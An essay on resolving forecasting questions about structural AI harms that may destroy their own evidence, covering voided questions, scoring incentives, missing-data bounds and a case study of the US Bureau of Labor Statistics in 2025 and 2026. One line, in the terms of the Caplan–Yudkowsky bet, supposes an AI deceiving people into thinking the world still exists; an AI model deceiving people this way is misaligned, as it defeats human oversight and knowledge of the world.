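# Resolving forecasts about AI harms that damage their own evidence

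## How forecasts are resolved and how a harm can interfere

Forecasting platforms ask people for the probability of a future event, wait for the deadline, and score each forecast against what happened. This only works if somebody can find out what happened, which is rarely hard for a rocket launch or a central bank decision. Some of the harms that people expect from AI are slower and more diffuse, such as a public that knows less or official figures that few humans can still check. These harms could damage the records and impair the judges that forecasters rely on to learn whether the harms occurred.

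### Questions, sources and resolvers

A forecasting question names an outcome and a deadline. Metaculus, an online platform with thousands of forecasters, gives the example of whether the US unemployment rate would stay above 5% through November 2021. It resolved No because the rate fell below 5% before the deadline. Other questions ask for a number or a date. Resolving a question means deciding what the answer turned out to be, and the resolution criteria are the written conditions for that decision. Metaculus likens the criteria to a legal contract. If two careful readers interpret a question differently, one of them will probably get a bad score through no fault of their own.

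To avoid this, authors usually name a resolution source, meaning a dataset, publication or report that serves as evidence for the answer. The wording can be very exact. Good Judgment Open's *For which month will the US next report the civilian unemployment rate* (2025), a question on another public forecasting site, asked when the rate would next reach 4.8% and named the official figure from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), as it appears in a Federal Reserve database. The criteria also covered corrections by counting the first revision that the Bureau announces after its initial figure.

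Naming a source also changes what the question is about. Metaculus advises authors against asking when the United States will collapse, and suggests asking for the country's score in the 2050 edition of *Freedom in the World*, an annual rating of political rights and civil liberties. The second question is much clearer, but it is about a publication. The author may want that, or may care about the underlying fact and accept the source as a good enough approximation. Metaculus concedes that the wording often leaves it unclear which the author meant, though the difference hardly matters while the source is sound.

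The resolver reads the evidence and decides how the question resolves. The resolver may be a person, a panel, a vote among holders of a crypto token, or an AI system. On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve questions, and Metaculus' *Official Competition Rules for the Bridgewater Open Forecasting Tournament* (2025) leave the decision to the company's "sole and absolute discretion". For the questions it considers most important, the company can appoint a Resolution Council, an individual or group with the authority to decide the resolution.

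A panel can also be both source and resolver. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. In the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Strictly, this is a forecast of the panel's opinion, not of whether artificial general intelligence will exist. The two are easy to confuse. In the discussion below the Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, readers pointed out an error involving the framing of a question that asked panellists to predict other people's judgments, and the Institute revised its report.

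### How a forecast gets its score

A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A forecaster who gives 80% to an event that then happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the event does not happen, the same forecast scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question gives a score of 0.25. For questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports an average of 0.107 for its weighted combination of forecasts and 0.108 for the simpler community median.

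The rule rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the event has probability *q* but reports *p* expects a score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Metaculus ranks tournament entrants by a different measure, which compares them with one another but has the same property. In both cases, *o* is the answer that the resolver recorded, and the score is calculated the same way even if that answer is wrong.

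### Questions that end without an answer

Since April 2023, Metaculus has used two labels for voided questions, which it closes without scoring. "Ambiguous" means that what happened is unclear, for example because news reports conflict or the expected data source is no longer available. "Annulled" means that what happened is clear enough but the question does not fit it, either because the author left a gap in the criteria or because an assumption failed, such as the assumption that a data source would keep its methodology. So a question would tend to be labeled Ambiguous if the office supplying its data stopped publishing, and could be labeled Annulled if the office redefined what it counts.

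If a source becomes "defunct, obsolete, or inadequate", Metaculus administrators try to find a functional equivalent before voiding the question, unless the author has ruled this out or written a fallback rule into the question. The word "inadequate" matters for slow harms because it lets administrators drop a source that still publishes on schedule, but only if somebody notices that the source has become inadequate.

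Metaculus also warns that a yes-or-no question tends to resolve No when the burden of proof is high or when it would take a lot of research to show that the event occurred. For example, a question on whether AI has measurably weakened some public institution would probably resolve No if the evidence was thin because nobody kept good records. Forecasts would be scored as usual, and the resolution would not show that the evidence was thin.

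### Harms without a date

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that sorting AI risks into misuse (somebody uses a system to do harm) and accidents (a system behaves in a way nobody intended) leaves out a third kind, which they called structural. Their example is the European railway network before the First World War. The trains ran as their designers intended, but on one prominent and still debated reading, the network's interlocking timetables pushed governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation. Their test for a structural risk is whether the level of risk would stay roughly the same if any one person or engineer behaved differently. They wrote that, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

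Later surveys of the field often use "systemic" to mean much the same thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it for risks that arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that these risks can appear without any single AI system behaving badly.

For forecasting, the timing matters as much as the cause. Structural AI harm is damage from AI that builds up across a society without one datable event. This is narrower than Zwetsloot and Dafoe's concept, which included nuclear escalation, an event that would have a date. By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) includes a question about whether an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. People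 may argue about whether AI drove such an event, but they could identify when it happened.

Questions about structural harm exist too, and three of them show how different their sources can be.

The *Labor Automation Tournament* on Metaculus has 93 questions about AI and American work, including how much the number of employed software developers will change by 2030 and 2035. According to Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, the occupation questions resolve from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, an annual Bureau of Labor Statistics dataset covering 830 occupations. If the Bureau reclassifies jobs, resolvers will map the new categories back to those of 2025. Metaculus acknowledges that the questions do not isolate AI as the cause. *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* reports that forecasters in the first round expected total employment to fall by about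 3% by 2035, while the Bureau projects growth of about 3%.

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert survey, asked how many of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian in 2040. The question will be resolved using the Democracy Index from the Economist Intelligence Unit, a private research firm, which now classifies China and Russia as authoritarian. The median expert gives roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will join them if AI progress is rapid. The index draws partly on representative surveys of ordinary citizens, as Our World in Data notes, so its quality depends on the polling as well as on the firm.

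*Will photo/video "AI detection" meaningfully exist in December 2028?* is a question on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Its creator proposed checking whether people can tell which of the first 20 images or videos in a social media feed are real. If they can, the answer is Yes. The question has no underlying dataset.

### The loop

That last test relies on the ability whose loss it is supposed to detect, so it becomes less reliable as fakes improve. If the creator looks at 20 images in 2028 and realizes they can't tell which are real, the question correctly resolves No. But if the fakes are so good that the creator feels sure about all 20 and is wrong about half, the question incorrectly resolves Yes, and nobody can correct it without independent knowledge of where each image came from.

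Judges can lose their independence more gradually. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes a possible future in which people depend completely on AI agents as experts in fields that humans can no longer follow. A judge resolving a forecast about overreliance in such a field would be asking AI whether people rely too much on AI. Another Manifold question, *Will people regularly trust AI systems to "know best"*, already comes close to this. Its creator plans to decide mostly on "vibes" whether the public treats AI systems as infallible oracles, and by then the creator may treat them that way too.

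The data can be unreliable even when no judge makes a mistake. *Architecting Trust* describes a hypothetical AI agent that writes a report on market sentiment. Other AI systems take in the report and spread it, so the sentiment becomes partly a product of the reporting. The labour questions have plainer examples. Metaculus forecasters expect "dark leisure", in which employees use AI to finish early but stay at their desks, so reported hours look steadier than actual work. They also doubt survey answers about AI use, because people may not realise how many of their everyday tools now contain it. LEAP's cybercrime question uses losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025, so it misses losses from AI-made deceptions that victims never discover.

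Data and judges both need institutions such as independent statistical offices, a free press and courts to protect them. A harm can interfere with resolution indirectly by weakening these institutions. The LEAP panellists who expected more authoritarian states argued that rapid AI progress strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression. Those tools would also make citizens more careful about what they tell pollsters, and the Democracy Index uses polls. Private companies can also control the evidence. Metaculus' *Will Meta claim that there was AI-driven "coordinated inauthentic behavior"* (2023) asked about manipulation of the 2024 US presidential election, but the answer depended on what Meta, the owner of Facebook, chose to announce. Fewer investigations by Meta would have made No more likely without reducing manipulation.

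Together, these routes form a loop in which the harm makes itself harder to see and therefore gets less correction. How strong the loop is, and whether it exists at scale, are open questions. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) examines one version, in which people who turn to AI stop contributing to the public knowledge that good answers depend on, and it lists findings that would count against the idea. Contributions might not decline in fields with heavy AI use, once researchers allow for activity that has moved elsewhere. People might put the time they save into more valuable public work. AI systems might add as much general knowledge as they displace, or the quality of their recommendations might not fall over a long enough period. These are fair tests, although the last one needs a measure of quality that does not come from the AI systems being assessed.

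Most specialists also do not assume that human judges will get worse. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, 58.3% of experts expected AI to make Americans better at difficult decisions over the next 20 years, and 72.7% expected the same for problem-solving. The public was less hopeful about decisions, with 36.9% expecting improvement and 39% expecting decline. These are opinions about the future, but they are a reason to guard against the loop without assuming it will happen.

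### What the harm can do to an answer

If the loop does operate, it can leave a question without an answer. When the source closes or the evidence becomes too contradictory to settle the question, the platform voids it and no forecaster loses points. But if the harm itself destroys sources, questions whose true answer was Yes will be voided more often than those whose true answer was No, a pattern statisticians call informative missingness.

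A wrong answer that looks normal is worse for the scores. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance of a serious decline in an institution and another gives 10%. The decline happens, but the damaged source shows nothing unusual, so the resolver records No. The first forecaster gets a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.64 instead of the 0.04 an accurate record would have given. The second gets 0.01 instead of 0.81. Anyone who later consults their track records will trust the wrong person, and a forecaster who expects this error has a reason to predict what the source will show instead of what will happen.

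The public may also reject a correct answer because it no longer trusts the statistical office or the resolver, even though both did their work properly. The Brier scores are then accurate but cannot settle an argument. Such doubt can arise without AI or any real fault in the data. When Good Judgment Open launched its unemployment question in August 2025, the background text mentioned questions about the accuracy of federal jobs figures, but the resolution criteria relied on those figures.

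No forecasting question is known to have failed because an AI harm damaged its source. This is only weak evidence that the danger is small. The Manifold question on detection runs to the end of 2028, many of the labour questions to 2030 or 2035, and the democracy question to 2040. A wrong answer that looked normal would also go unreported. Evidence about how sources and judges break down therefore has to come largely from cases with other causes. For instance, political interference distorted Argentina's official inflation figures between 2007 and 2015. Such cases can show a good deal about what happens after a source becomes unreliable, but very little about how likely AI is to cause this.

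## What a forecast means when the harm can erase its record

Someone worried about AI and public knowledge might write this forecasting question: "Will US adults' ability to tell true news reports from false ones fall by at least 10 percentage points between 2026 and 2030 because of AI?" A careful editor could fix most of the faults in the wording, but not the harder problem that the fall, if it happens, could also ruin the evidence for it. Forecasters who expect this have a reason to publish a number they don't believe.

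### Faults in the wording

Researchers measure this "ability" in ways that give very different starting points. In April 2023, YouGov showed 1,516 US adult citizens ten real and ten fake headlines, and they sorted an average of 13 (65%) correctly. Angelucci and Prat (2024), in *Is Journalistic Truth Dead?*, ran 11 monthly surveys with 15,000 participants, who saw a true story and a fake one. They found that 47% confidently chose the true story, 3% confidently chose the fake one, and the rest were uncertain. The American Economic Association's summary of the study reports that 82% chose correctly when confidence is ignored. Pew Research Center (2025) asked people to rate themselves, and 51% said they generally find it difficult to determine what is true in the news. A 10-point fall on YouGov's test would mean two more mistakes in 20 headlines, but a 10-point fall in self-rated ability on Pew's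 question could happen because people had become more modest, even if their skill hadn't changed.

Even after one test is chosen, the result depends on how it is scored and which answers it offers. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 experimental articles with 194,438 participants and found that people can tell true news from false, but are somewhat better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news. If Americans became more suspicious of all news, they would catch more fakes but also reject more real reports, and their average might stay at 13 out of 20. Many people would call that a harm, but the question would resolve No. Studies that offered only two answers also measured less discernment than studies with a four-point scale, so a pollster who simplified the form before 2030 could accidentally produce an apparent decline.

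Headlines also become dated. One of the real headlines YouGov used, about America being less respected globally, was from 2018, when Donald Trump was president. Respondents saw it without a date in 2023, when Joe Biden was president, and 82% of Republicans but only 67% of Democrats marked it as real. In 2030 a pollster could reuse the old headlines or write new ones, and either choice could change how hard the test is.

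The last three words, "because of AI", are the most troublesome. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) describes an experiment with 20 true and 20 false headlines. Such an experiment can show that a particular tool made people's judgments worse, but not how much of a national decline over four years came from AI rather than, say, party politics or the closure of local newspapers. To know that, someone would have to observe how Americans would have scored in 2030 without AI. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, treats such counterfactual outcomes as a form of missing data, and a bigger sample doesn't supply them.

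### How 30% becomes 18%

Even if the author fixes all this by naming one survey and one test and dropping the claim about causes, somebody still has to run the survey in 2030. If Americans have become much worse at judging news by then, too few people might trust surveys enough to answer, or fact-checkers might no longer agree on which headlines are true. The survey could also lose its funding for reasons unrelated to AI.

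The following numbers are invented, because nobody has measured these rates for an AI harm. A forecaster believes the harm has a 30% probability. If it happens, the platform will void the question 50% of the time, and if it doesn't, 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 questions like this, the harm occurs in 300, and the platform scores 150 of those. It doesn't occur in the other 700, and the platform scores 665. So the platform scores 815 questions in total, and the answer is Yes in 150 of them, or about 18%.

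In general, let *q* be the probability of the harm, *s*₁ the chance that the question gets scored if the harm occurs, and *s*₀ the chance that it gets scored if the harm does not occur. Then:

Best-scoring forecast = *qs*₁ / (*qs*₁ + (1 − *q*)*s*₀)

Under the Brier score, someone who reports *p* expects a penalty of *qs*₁(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*s*₀*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals the fraction above. Reporting that fraction multiplies the honest odds by *s*₁/*s*₀, which is 0.5/0.95 in the example and cuts the odds almost in half. If the two scoring rates are equal, the best forecast is still 30%, however many questions the platform voids.

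The same result holds for other scoring rules that normally reward honesty. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains that when a score's weight depends on the outcome, the forecast that scores best on average is each outcome's true probability multiplied by its weight, then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. Voiding is weighting of this kind, because it gives some outcomes a weight of zero more often than others.

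A forecast of 18% correctly answers a different question, which is how likely Yes is if the question gets scored. Metaculus sometimes collects such conditional forecasts deliberately. In its "conditional pairs", forecasters give one probability if some earlier event happens and another if it doesn't, and the platform annuls the question whose condition isn't met. Forecasters and readers can see that condition, but few readers of an ordinary question would think to add "if anyone can still find out".

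A source that survives can also be wrong. Suppose it records a real harm 70% of the time and a harm that didn't happen 2% of the time. The 1,000 questions then end like this:

| | Voided | Recorded Yes | Recorded No | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm occurred | 150 | 105 | 45 | 300 |
| Harm did not occur | 35 | 13 | 652 | 700 |
| Total | 185 | 118 | 697 | 1,000 |

The best-scoring forecast falls to 118/815, or about 14.5%. Only 105 of the 300 harms appear in the record as harms. Someone who checked only the recorded Yes answers would still think the source was fairly good, because most of those answers are right.

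### What the missing answers could be

Statisticians have long dealt with gaps like these. According to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018), researchers before 1976 commonly assumed that data went missing totally at random. That year the statistician Donald Rubin urged them to consider what had caused the gaps. Statisticians now usually sort missing data into three classes. The simplest is called "missing completely at random", a name that Rubin's paper did not use, according to *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013). In that class the gaps have nothing to do with the subject, as when a server failure wipes out a random batch of questions.

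Data can be "missing at random" even when the gaps follow a pattern, as long as the recorded information accounts for it. Small survey firms, for example, might close more often than large ones and also cover topics where harm is more common. An analyst could then compare small firms with small firms and large with large, and the gaps would not bias the results. Data are "missing not at random" if the chance of a gap depends on the missing answer even among cases that look the same on record. In the invented example, two identical surveys have different chances of surviving, depending on whether the harm occurred. The scored questions can't reveal this, because detecting it would require the missing answers. Platforms could help by recording why each source failed, since a closure with a well-documented, unrelated cause is much less likely to be linked to the harm.

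Dropping the voided questions and applying the Yes rate of the rest to all of them assumes that the voided questions would have had the same Yes rate. Manski argues that this assumption is rarely credible for data from outside a well-run experiment. In 1989 Manski proposed starting with no assumption about the missing cases. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) retells the original example, in which a researcher wants the probability that a homeless person has a home six months later but doesn't observe everyone's outcome. Assuming that none of the unobserved people found a home gives the lowest possible probability, and assuming that all of them did gives the highest.

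Ignoring misreading for now, we get the lowest figure for the forecasting question by settling all 185 voided cases as No, which gives 150 out of 1,000, or 15%. Settling them all as Yes gives the highest, 335 out of 1,000, or 33.5%. The 18.5-point gap equals the share of cases voided. Both the true 30% and the misleading 18% fall within this range.

Bounds like these can be too wide to use. In 1954, William Cochran, John Tukey and another statistician suggested a similarly cautious treatment of survey non-response, which Cochran later played down because the bounds could be so wide. Manski replies, in effect, that narrowing the range requires an assumption, and that stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible. But a modest assumption may be reasonable, such as that harm is at least as common among the voided questions as among the scored ones. That narrows the range to between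 18% and 33.5%.

Misreading is a more serious problem, because the bounds depend on the surviving records being correct. With the error rates in the table, the range is 11.8% to 30.3%, which only just includes the true figure. If the source detected 60% of real harms instead of 70%, the upper bound would be 28.8%, below the true figure.

The two ends of the range are also the best-scoring forecasts under two fallback rules that an author could write into the question. The forecast is 15% if a failed source counts as No, and 33.5% if it counts as Yes. The second is closer to 30%, but only because most of the failures in this example come from the harm. If 20% of questions lost their source whether or not the harm occurred, counting failures as Yes would raise the forecast to 44%, while voiding them would leave it at 30%. An author therefore needs some idea of why the source might fail before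 choosing a rule. Allowing only Yes or a void would be worse still. Metaculus warns that questions with no clear way to resolve No create bias and bad incentives. In the formula, such a question has an *s*₀ of zero, which makes 100% the best-scoring forecast for anyone who thinks the event is possible.

### Track records, calibration charts and readers

In the simpler case with voiding and no misreading, a forecaster who honestly says 30% can expect an average Brier score of 0.164 on the scored questions, and one who says 18% can expect 0.150, where lower is better. With misreading as well, the honest forecaster gets 0.148 and one who says 14.5% gets 0.124. These gaps are large compared with the 0.001 difference between Metaculus' two ways of combining forecasts on questions that resolved in 2021. A leaderboard can't distinguish someone who gets the better score by shading their forecasts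 on purpose from someone who gets it because they really think the harm is unlikely.

Lerch and colleagues studied the opposite distortion, in which the public judges forecasters only after a disaster. In their simulation, a forecast deliberately set much too high every time had an average error of 2.51, against 0.64 for the best possible forecast. When they kept only the largest 5% of outcomes, the biased forecast had the lower average error, 1.16 against 1.35. A forecaster could therefore be rewarded for overstating risk by journalists who judge forecasts only after disasters, and for understating it by a platform that voids questions after harms.

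A calibration chart groups forecasts by the probability stated and shows how often each group came true. When every outcome is on record, this is a sound way to check forecasts, because the grouping doesn't depend on what happened. Voiding makes the outcome affect which forecasts are scored. Among the honest forecasts of 30%, only about 18% of the scored questions would resolve Yes, so these forecasters would appear to exaggerate harm. Forecasters who had lowered their 30% to 18% would look perfectly calibrated. A platform that then used past results to correct its combined forecast would move it further from the probability of harm. The gap between 30% and 18% would exceed two standard errors only after about 45 scored, unrelated questions.

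Readers have the least information. If a forecaster who wants a good score publishes 18%, their actual belief could be 18% (if voiding doesn't depend on the answer), 30% (at the rates used above) or about 52% (if the platform would void 80% of the questions where the harm occurred). A government department that had planned to act at 25% would do nothing in all three cases if it treated 18% as the forecaster's belief.

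It isn't clear how many forecasters make this adjustment. Most have no estimate of the voiding rates, and some care more about being right than about their score. But a platform can't remove the incentive just by asking for honesty, and the calibration chart is inaccurate even if everyone is honest.

### Bets on the end of the world

Human extinction is the limiting case. Nobody would be left to score the question, so *s*₁ is zero and the best-scoring forecast is 0%, whatever the forecaster believes. *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017), a question on Metaculus, drew about 1,800 forecasters, who together put the chance at 1%. That may well be what they think. Few of them can expect to be alive in 2100 to receive their points, so the incentive to report a lower chance than they believe is probably weak, but the scoring gives them no reason to report a higher one.

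Bettors found a partial way around this problem, which is for the optimist to pay first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan bet Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AI to destroy humanity, that it wouldn't do so before 2030. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world still exists then (Caplan, 2017). Yudkowsky can use the money in the meantime, and if he is right, nobody has to settle the bet afterwards.

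The price is weaker evidence of the two men's beliefs than it seems. Caplan described the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year, the rate at which $100 would double by 2030 anyway. A reader, the economist Scott Sumner, asked how it differed from any other loan. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a second bet, with $250 paid up front against $500 due on the same date as in the first, a rate of about 19% a year or more. Accepting that rate is stronger evidence that a pessimist expects never to repay, or needs cash. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a larger bet, with a deadline at the end of 2027.

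The 2017 terms also covered missing or unreliable records. If the US consumer price index were discontinued or became "totally bogus", the two would agree on another index or go to a third party. They also agreed to count the world as not ended if everyone still seemed to be alive, accepting that they could be wrong if an AI was deceiving them.

Paying first works for extinction because the bet only needs to be settled if people survive, and then the answer is obvious. It wouldn't work for the question about true and false news. The pessimist would have to repay the money if Americans' judgment had not declined, but in 2030 the survey needed to check this would be missing, though both parties could look for other evidence. With extinction, *s*₁ is zero and no wording can raise it, but the author of a question about a slower harm can name more than one source and arrange for someone to preserve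 the records.

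## The US Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2025 and 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the official US figures on jobs, wages and prices. Metaculus uses the Bureau's data to resolve its questions about AI and American occupations, and Good Judgment Open used them for its unemployment question. In August 2025 President Donald Trump fired the head of the agency and called its figures rigged. The agency was already losing experienced staff and cutting its samples, and that October a government shutdown stopped it from collecting any prices. AI caused none of these problems, but a political attack, a slow decline and a sudden gap in data affect forecasting questions differently, and the Bureau faced all three within a few months.

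### The firing of Erika McEntarfer

On 1 August 2025, the Bureau reported weak job growth for July and cut its earlier figures for May and June by a total of 258,000 jobs. President Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) quotes his social media posts, which accused her of having "faked the Jobs Numbers" to help Kamala Harris win the 2024 election. As evidence, he said the Bureau had overstated job growth by about 818,000 in March 2024 and by 112,000 just before the vote. He also said the new figures were "RIGGED" to make Republicans look bad.

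The Bureau announced the 818,000 figure in August 2024. Once a year it checks its monthly survey against employers' unemployment insurance filings, which cover nearly the whole workforce. That summer the check suggested that the Bureau had overcounted job growth by 818,000 over the year to March. *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers* (Baker, 2026) gives the later figure as 598,000. Someone rigging the numbers for Harris would be unlikely to have published such an awkward correction eleven weeks before the election. The cut to the May and June figures was large, but Bloom and colleagues rank it only 28th among 482 monthly releases since 1985.

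They also write that the administration has never presented any evidence of manipulation or incompetence. They aren't entirely neutral, since Erica Groshen ran the Bureau from 2013 to 2017 and the paper thanks McEntarfer for comments. But a year after the firing, Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, also reported no evidence of manipulation, before or since. The Bureau has continued to publish figures unfavorable to the White House, including job losses in some months and a jump in inflation. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) covers a report in which the Bureau also lowered its figures for September and October by 78,000 jobs. Economists had expected a gain of 90,000 jobs in November, rather than a loss of 6,000.

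Bad news in the Bureau's figures is only weak evidence that nobody altered them, because a loss of 60,000 jobs reported as 6,000 would still be bad news. The insurance filings are a better test. If officials had inflated the monthly figures after August 2025, the survey should have diverged from the filings. In August 2026 the Bureau published its preliminary check for the year to March 2026, which includes eight months after the firing, and the two differed by only 79,000 jobs. The Bureau also compiles the filings, so this check isn't fully independent, but they come from employers and state governments, and an official in Washington couldn't easily change them all. Consumer prices have no equivalent check.

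William Wiatrowski, a longtime deputy commissioner, ran the agency for the next year. Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist who had criticised the Bureau, then withdrew the nomination when some Republicans objected. On 7 August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto by 51 votes to 47, in a vote that covered dozens of nominees. Matsumoto had worked at the Bureau since 2015 and was on leave at the White House Council of Economic Advisers when Trump chose him. He told senators that career staff would approve any change to data or methods and that the Bureau would announce it in advance. Groshen welcomed the choice, but she told Mutikani that she feared the administration's plan to strip job protections from an estimated 50,000 federal employees, who she thinks may include statisticians.

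Someone writing a question in early 2025 might have added an integrity trigger, a condition under which the resolver stops using a source even though it still publishes. A trigger that seemed sensible then, such as the president firing the commissioner, would have made the resolver discard a source whose figures still appear free of manipulation 16 months later. A trigger based on the gap between the survey and the insurance filings would have kept the source, but the question's author would have had to wait a year for the result.

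### Putting a price on trust

In their paper, first published in April 2026, Bloom and colleagues try to estimate what the firing cost the US economy. They use the Economic Policy Uncertainty Index, which measures the share of newspaper articles that contain terms related to economic policy uncertainty. The index averaged 251.2 in the week before the firing and 378.0 in the week that began with it, a rise of about 50%.

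Only part of that rise was due to McEntarfer's firing. The jobs report came out the same morning, and Adriana Kugler, a governor of the Federal Reserve, announced her resignation that afternoon. To allow for the report, the researchers subtracted about 8 points, based on how the index had moved after earlier revisions, which left 118.4. To allow for everything else, they searched Google News. Of 253 articles from that week containing the word "uncertainty", 47 also mentioned McEntarfer or the Bureau, so they attributed 18.6% of the remaining rise, or 22 points, to the firing.

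To turn points into dollars, they used a 2016 study in which a 90-point rise in the monthly index went with a 1.1% fall in industrial production. They scaled this down to 22 points and to one week, and applied it to the whole economy:

$31,098 billion × 1.1% × (22 / 90) × (12 / 52) ≈ $19.3 billion

The Bureau's fiscal 2025 budget was $704 million. The loss is about 27 times that budget, which the paper gives as roughly $25 of benefit for every $1 spent on the agency.

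The Google searches are probably the weakest step in the estimate. The researchers also calculated the firing's share of the rise by comparing the 400 articles that named McEntarfer with the 168 that named Kugler. This method attributes 70% of the rise to the firing and puts the loss at $73 billion, or more than $100 per $1, so changing the search terms nearly quadruples the estimate. Even the lower figure could be too high, because an ordinary article about a disappointing jobs report would mention both uncertainty and the Bureau.

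Another problem is that the index counts newspaper articles, so a firing on every front page will raise it whether or not any company changes its plans. The 2016 estimate is based on policy uncertainty in general, over a period that included the financial crisis, and businesses may react differently to doubts about a statistical office. It also covers industrial production, which usually fluctuates more than the rest of the economy. The researchers consider their figure conservative because the public lost only some of its trust and may have lost it for longer than a week. They may be right, but that wouldn't resolve the doubts about the index.

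The paper divides the cost of one political event by the Bureau's entire budget, so the result does not mean that another dollar for the Bureau would produce $25. The finding that the event was unusual is safer. Only four other monthly releases since 1985 came with a bigger rise in the index.

Markets kept trading on the Bureau's figures throughout. Resolving a forecasting question from those figures in September 2025 would have given as good an answer as doing so in July, though the losing side would have had a new reason to dispute it.

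### Fewer answers and fewer prices

The slower decline has little to do with the firing. Mutikani describes years of underfunding under both parties, followed by mass layoffs and resignations of federal workers in 2025. At the start of 2026, more than a third of the Bureau's senior positions were estimated to be vacant, and most of the jobs it has advertised since are entry-level.

People and businesses have also become less willing to answer surveys. *Recent Developments in Current Employment Statistics*, by Bureau staff members Manning and Mance, reports lower response rates in the 2020s for the Bureau's payroll survey, which covers about 119,000 businesses and government agencies. The Bureau usually has 9 to 16 days to collect answers before it prepares the first estimate. It accepts late answers for another six weeks and revises the figures to include them. Frequent revisions are therefore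 part of the survey's design, although fewer early answers leave more to revise.

The same survey has a small built-in case of informative missingness, because a company that has closed is unlikely to report that it now employs nobody. A new company takes at least a year to enter the sample. If AI put many small firms out of business in a few months, the first estimates could miss part of the job losses. The insurance filings would show them, but they take seven to nine months to reach the Bureau's sampling list.

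The corrections from those filings don't show a steady decline in quality. Baker lists downward revisions of 598,000 jobs for the year to March 2024, 898,000 for the year to March 2025, and a preliminary 79,000 for the year to March 2026. Lower immigration may partly explain the last, smaller revision. Even 898,000 is less than 0.6% of US payroll employment, so it would hardly matter to a question about whether employment will fall by 3% by 2035. Revisions matter a great deal, however, to a question about a single month. The current estimate for November 2026 is a loss of 6,000 jobs, while revisions to the previous two months' figures averaged about 79,000, up or down, between 1985 and mid-2025. A question on whether employers cut jobs that month could easily resolve Yes on the first estimate and No on the third, so its author has to specify which estimate counts.

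Prices are harder to check afterwards, and the Bureau now collects fewer of them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Price Index* (2025) reports that the Bureau stopped collecting prices in Lincoln, Provo and Buffalo in the spring and early summer of 2025 and suspended about 15% of the sample, on average, in the other 72 areas. The Bureau expected little effect. When it recalculated past inflation without the three cities, the 12-month rate changed by less than 0.01 percentage points on average. However, that test removed only three small markets, so it is weak evidence about the effect of losing 15% of the sample everywhere else. Nonresponse in the rent survey, which feeds the largest component of the index, has grown since 2000 to roughly 40% of observations.

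When a price is missing, the Bureau imputes it, which means estimating it from other prices. It prefers close matches, but when it has too few, it uses "different-cell" imputation, which borrows from other areas or broader categories. Bloomberg Law's *BLS Leans More on Second-Best Option for Filling in CPI Blanks* (2025) reports that this method accounted for 36% of imputed prices in August 2025, up from 9% in February and the highest share in records going back to 2019. The increase means that the estimates were getting cruder, though these are shares of imputed prices, not of all prices.

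A resolver could not name a date on which the source failed, because each cut is small and the Bureau still publishes the index every month, with its headline figure to one decimal place. A question's author could set a limit on the share of imputed prices, which the Bureau publishes, but would need some knowledge of how much error imputation causes to choose that limit. Authors who rely on obscure series face the more obvious risk that the series will be discontinued. In 2025 the Bureau stopped publishing about 350 of its producer price indexes to save money, and a question that named one of them would have lost its source even though the agency was still operating.

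### October 2025

The shutdown began on 1 October 2025 and lasted 43 days. Some staff returned in October to finish the September price index, which came out on the 24th, nine days late. Nobody collected October's prices. Collection resumed on 14 November, and a week later the Bureau cancelled the October report (Bloomberg Government, *BLS Axes October CPI Report, Sets Dec. 18 for November Data*, 2025). For the first time, the Bureau also couldn't publish a monthly unemployment rate. Good Judgment Open had a question about when unemployment would next reach 4.8%, and a question like that could not have resolved to October, whatever the actual rate was.

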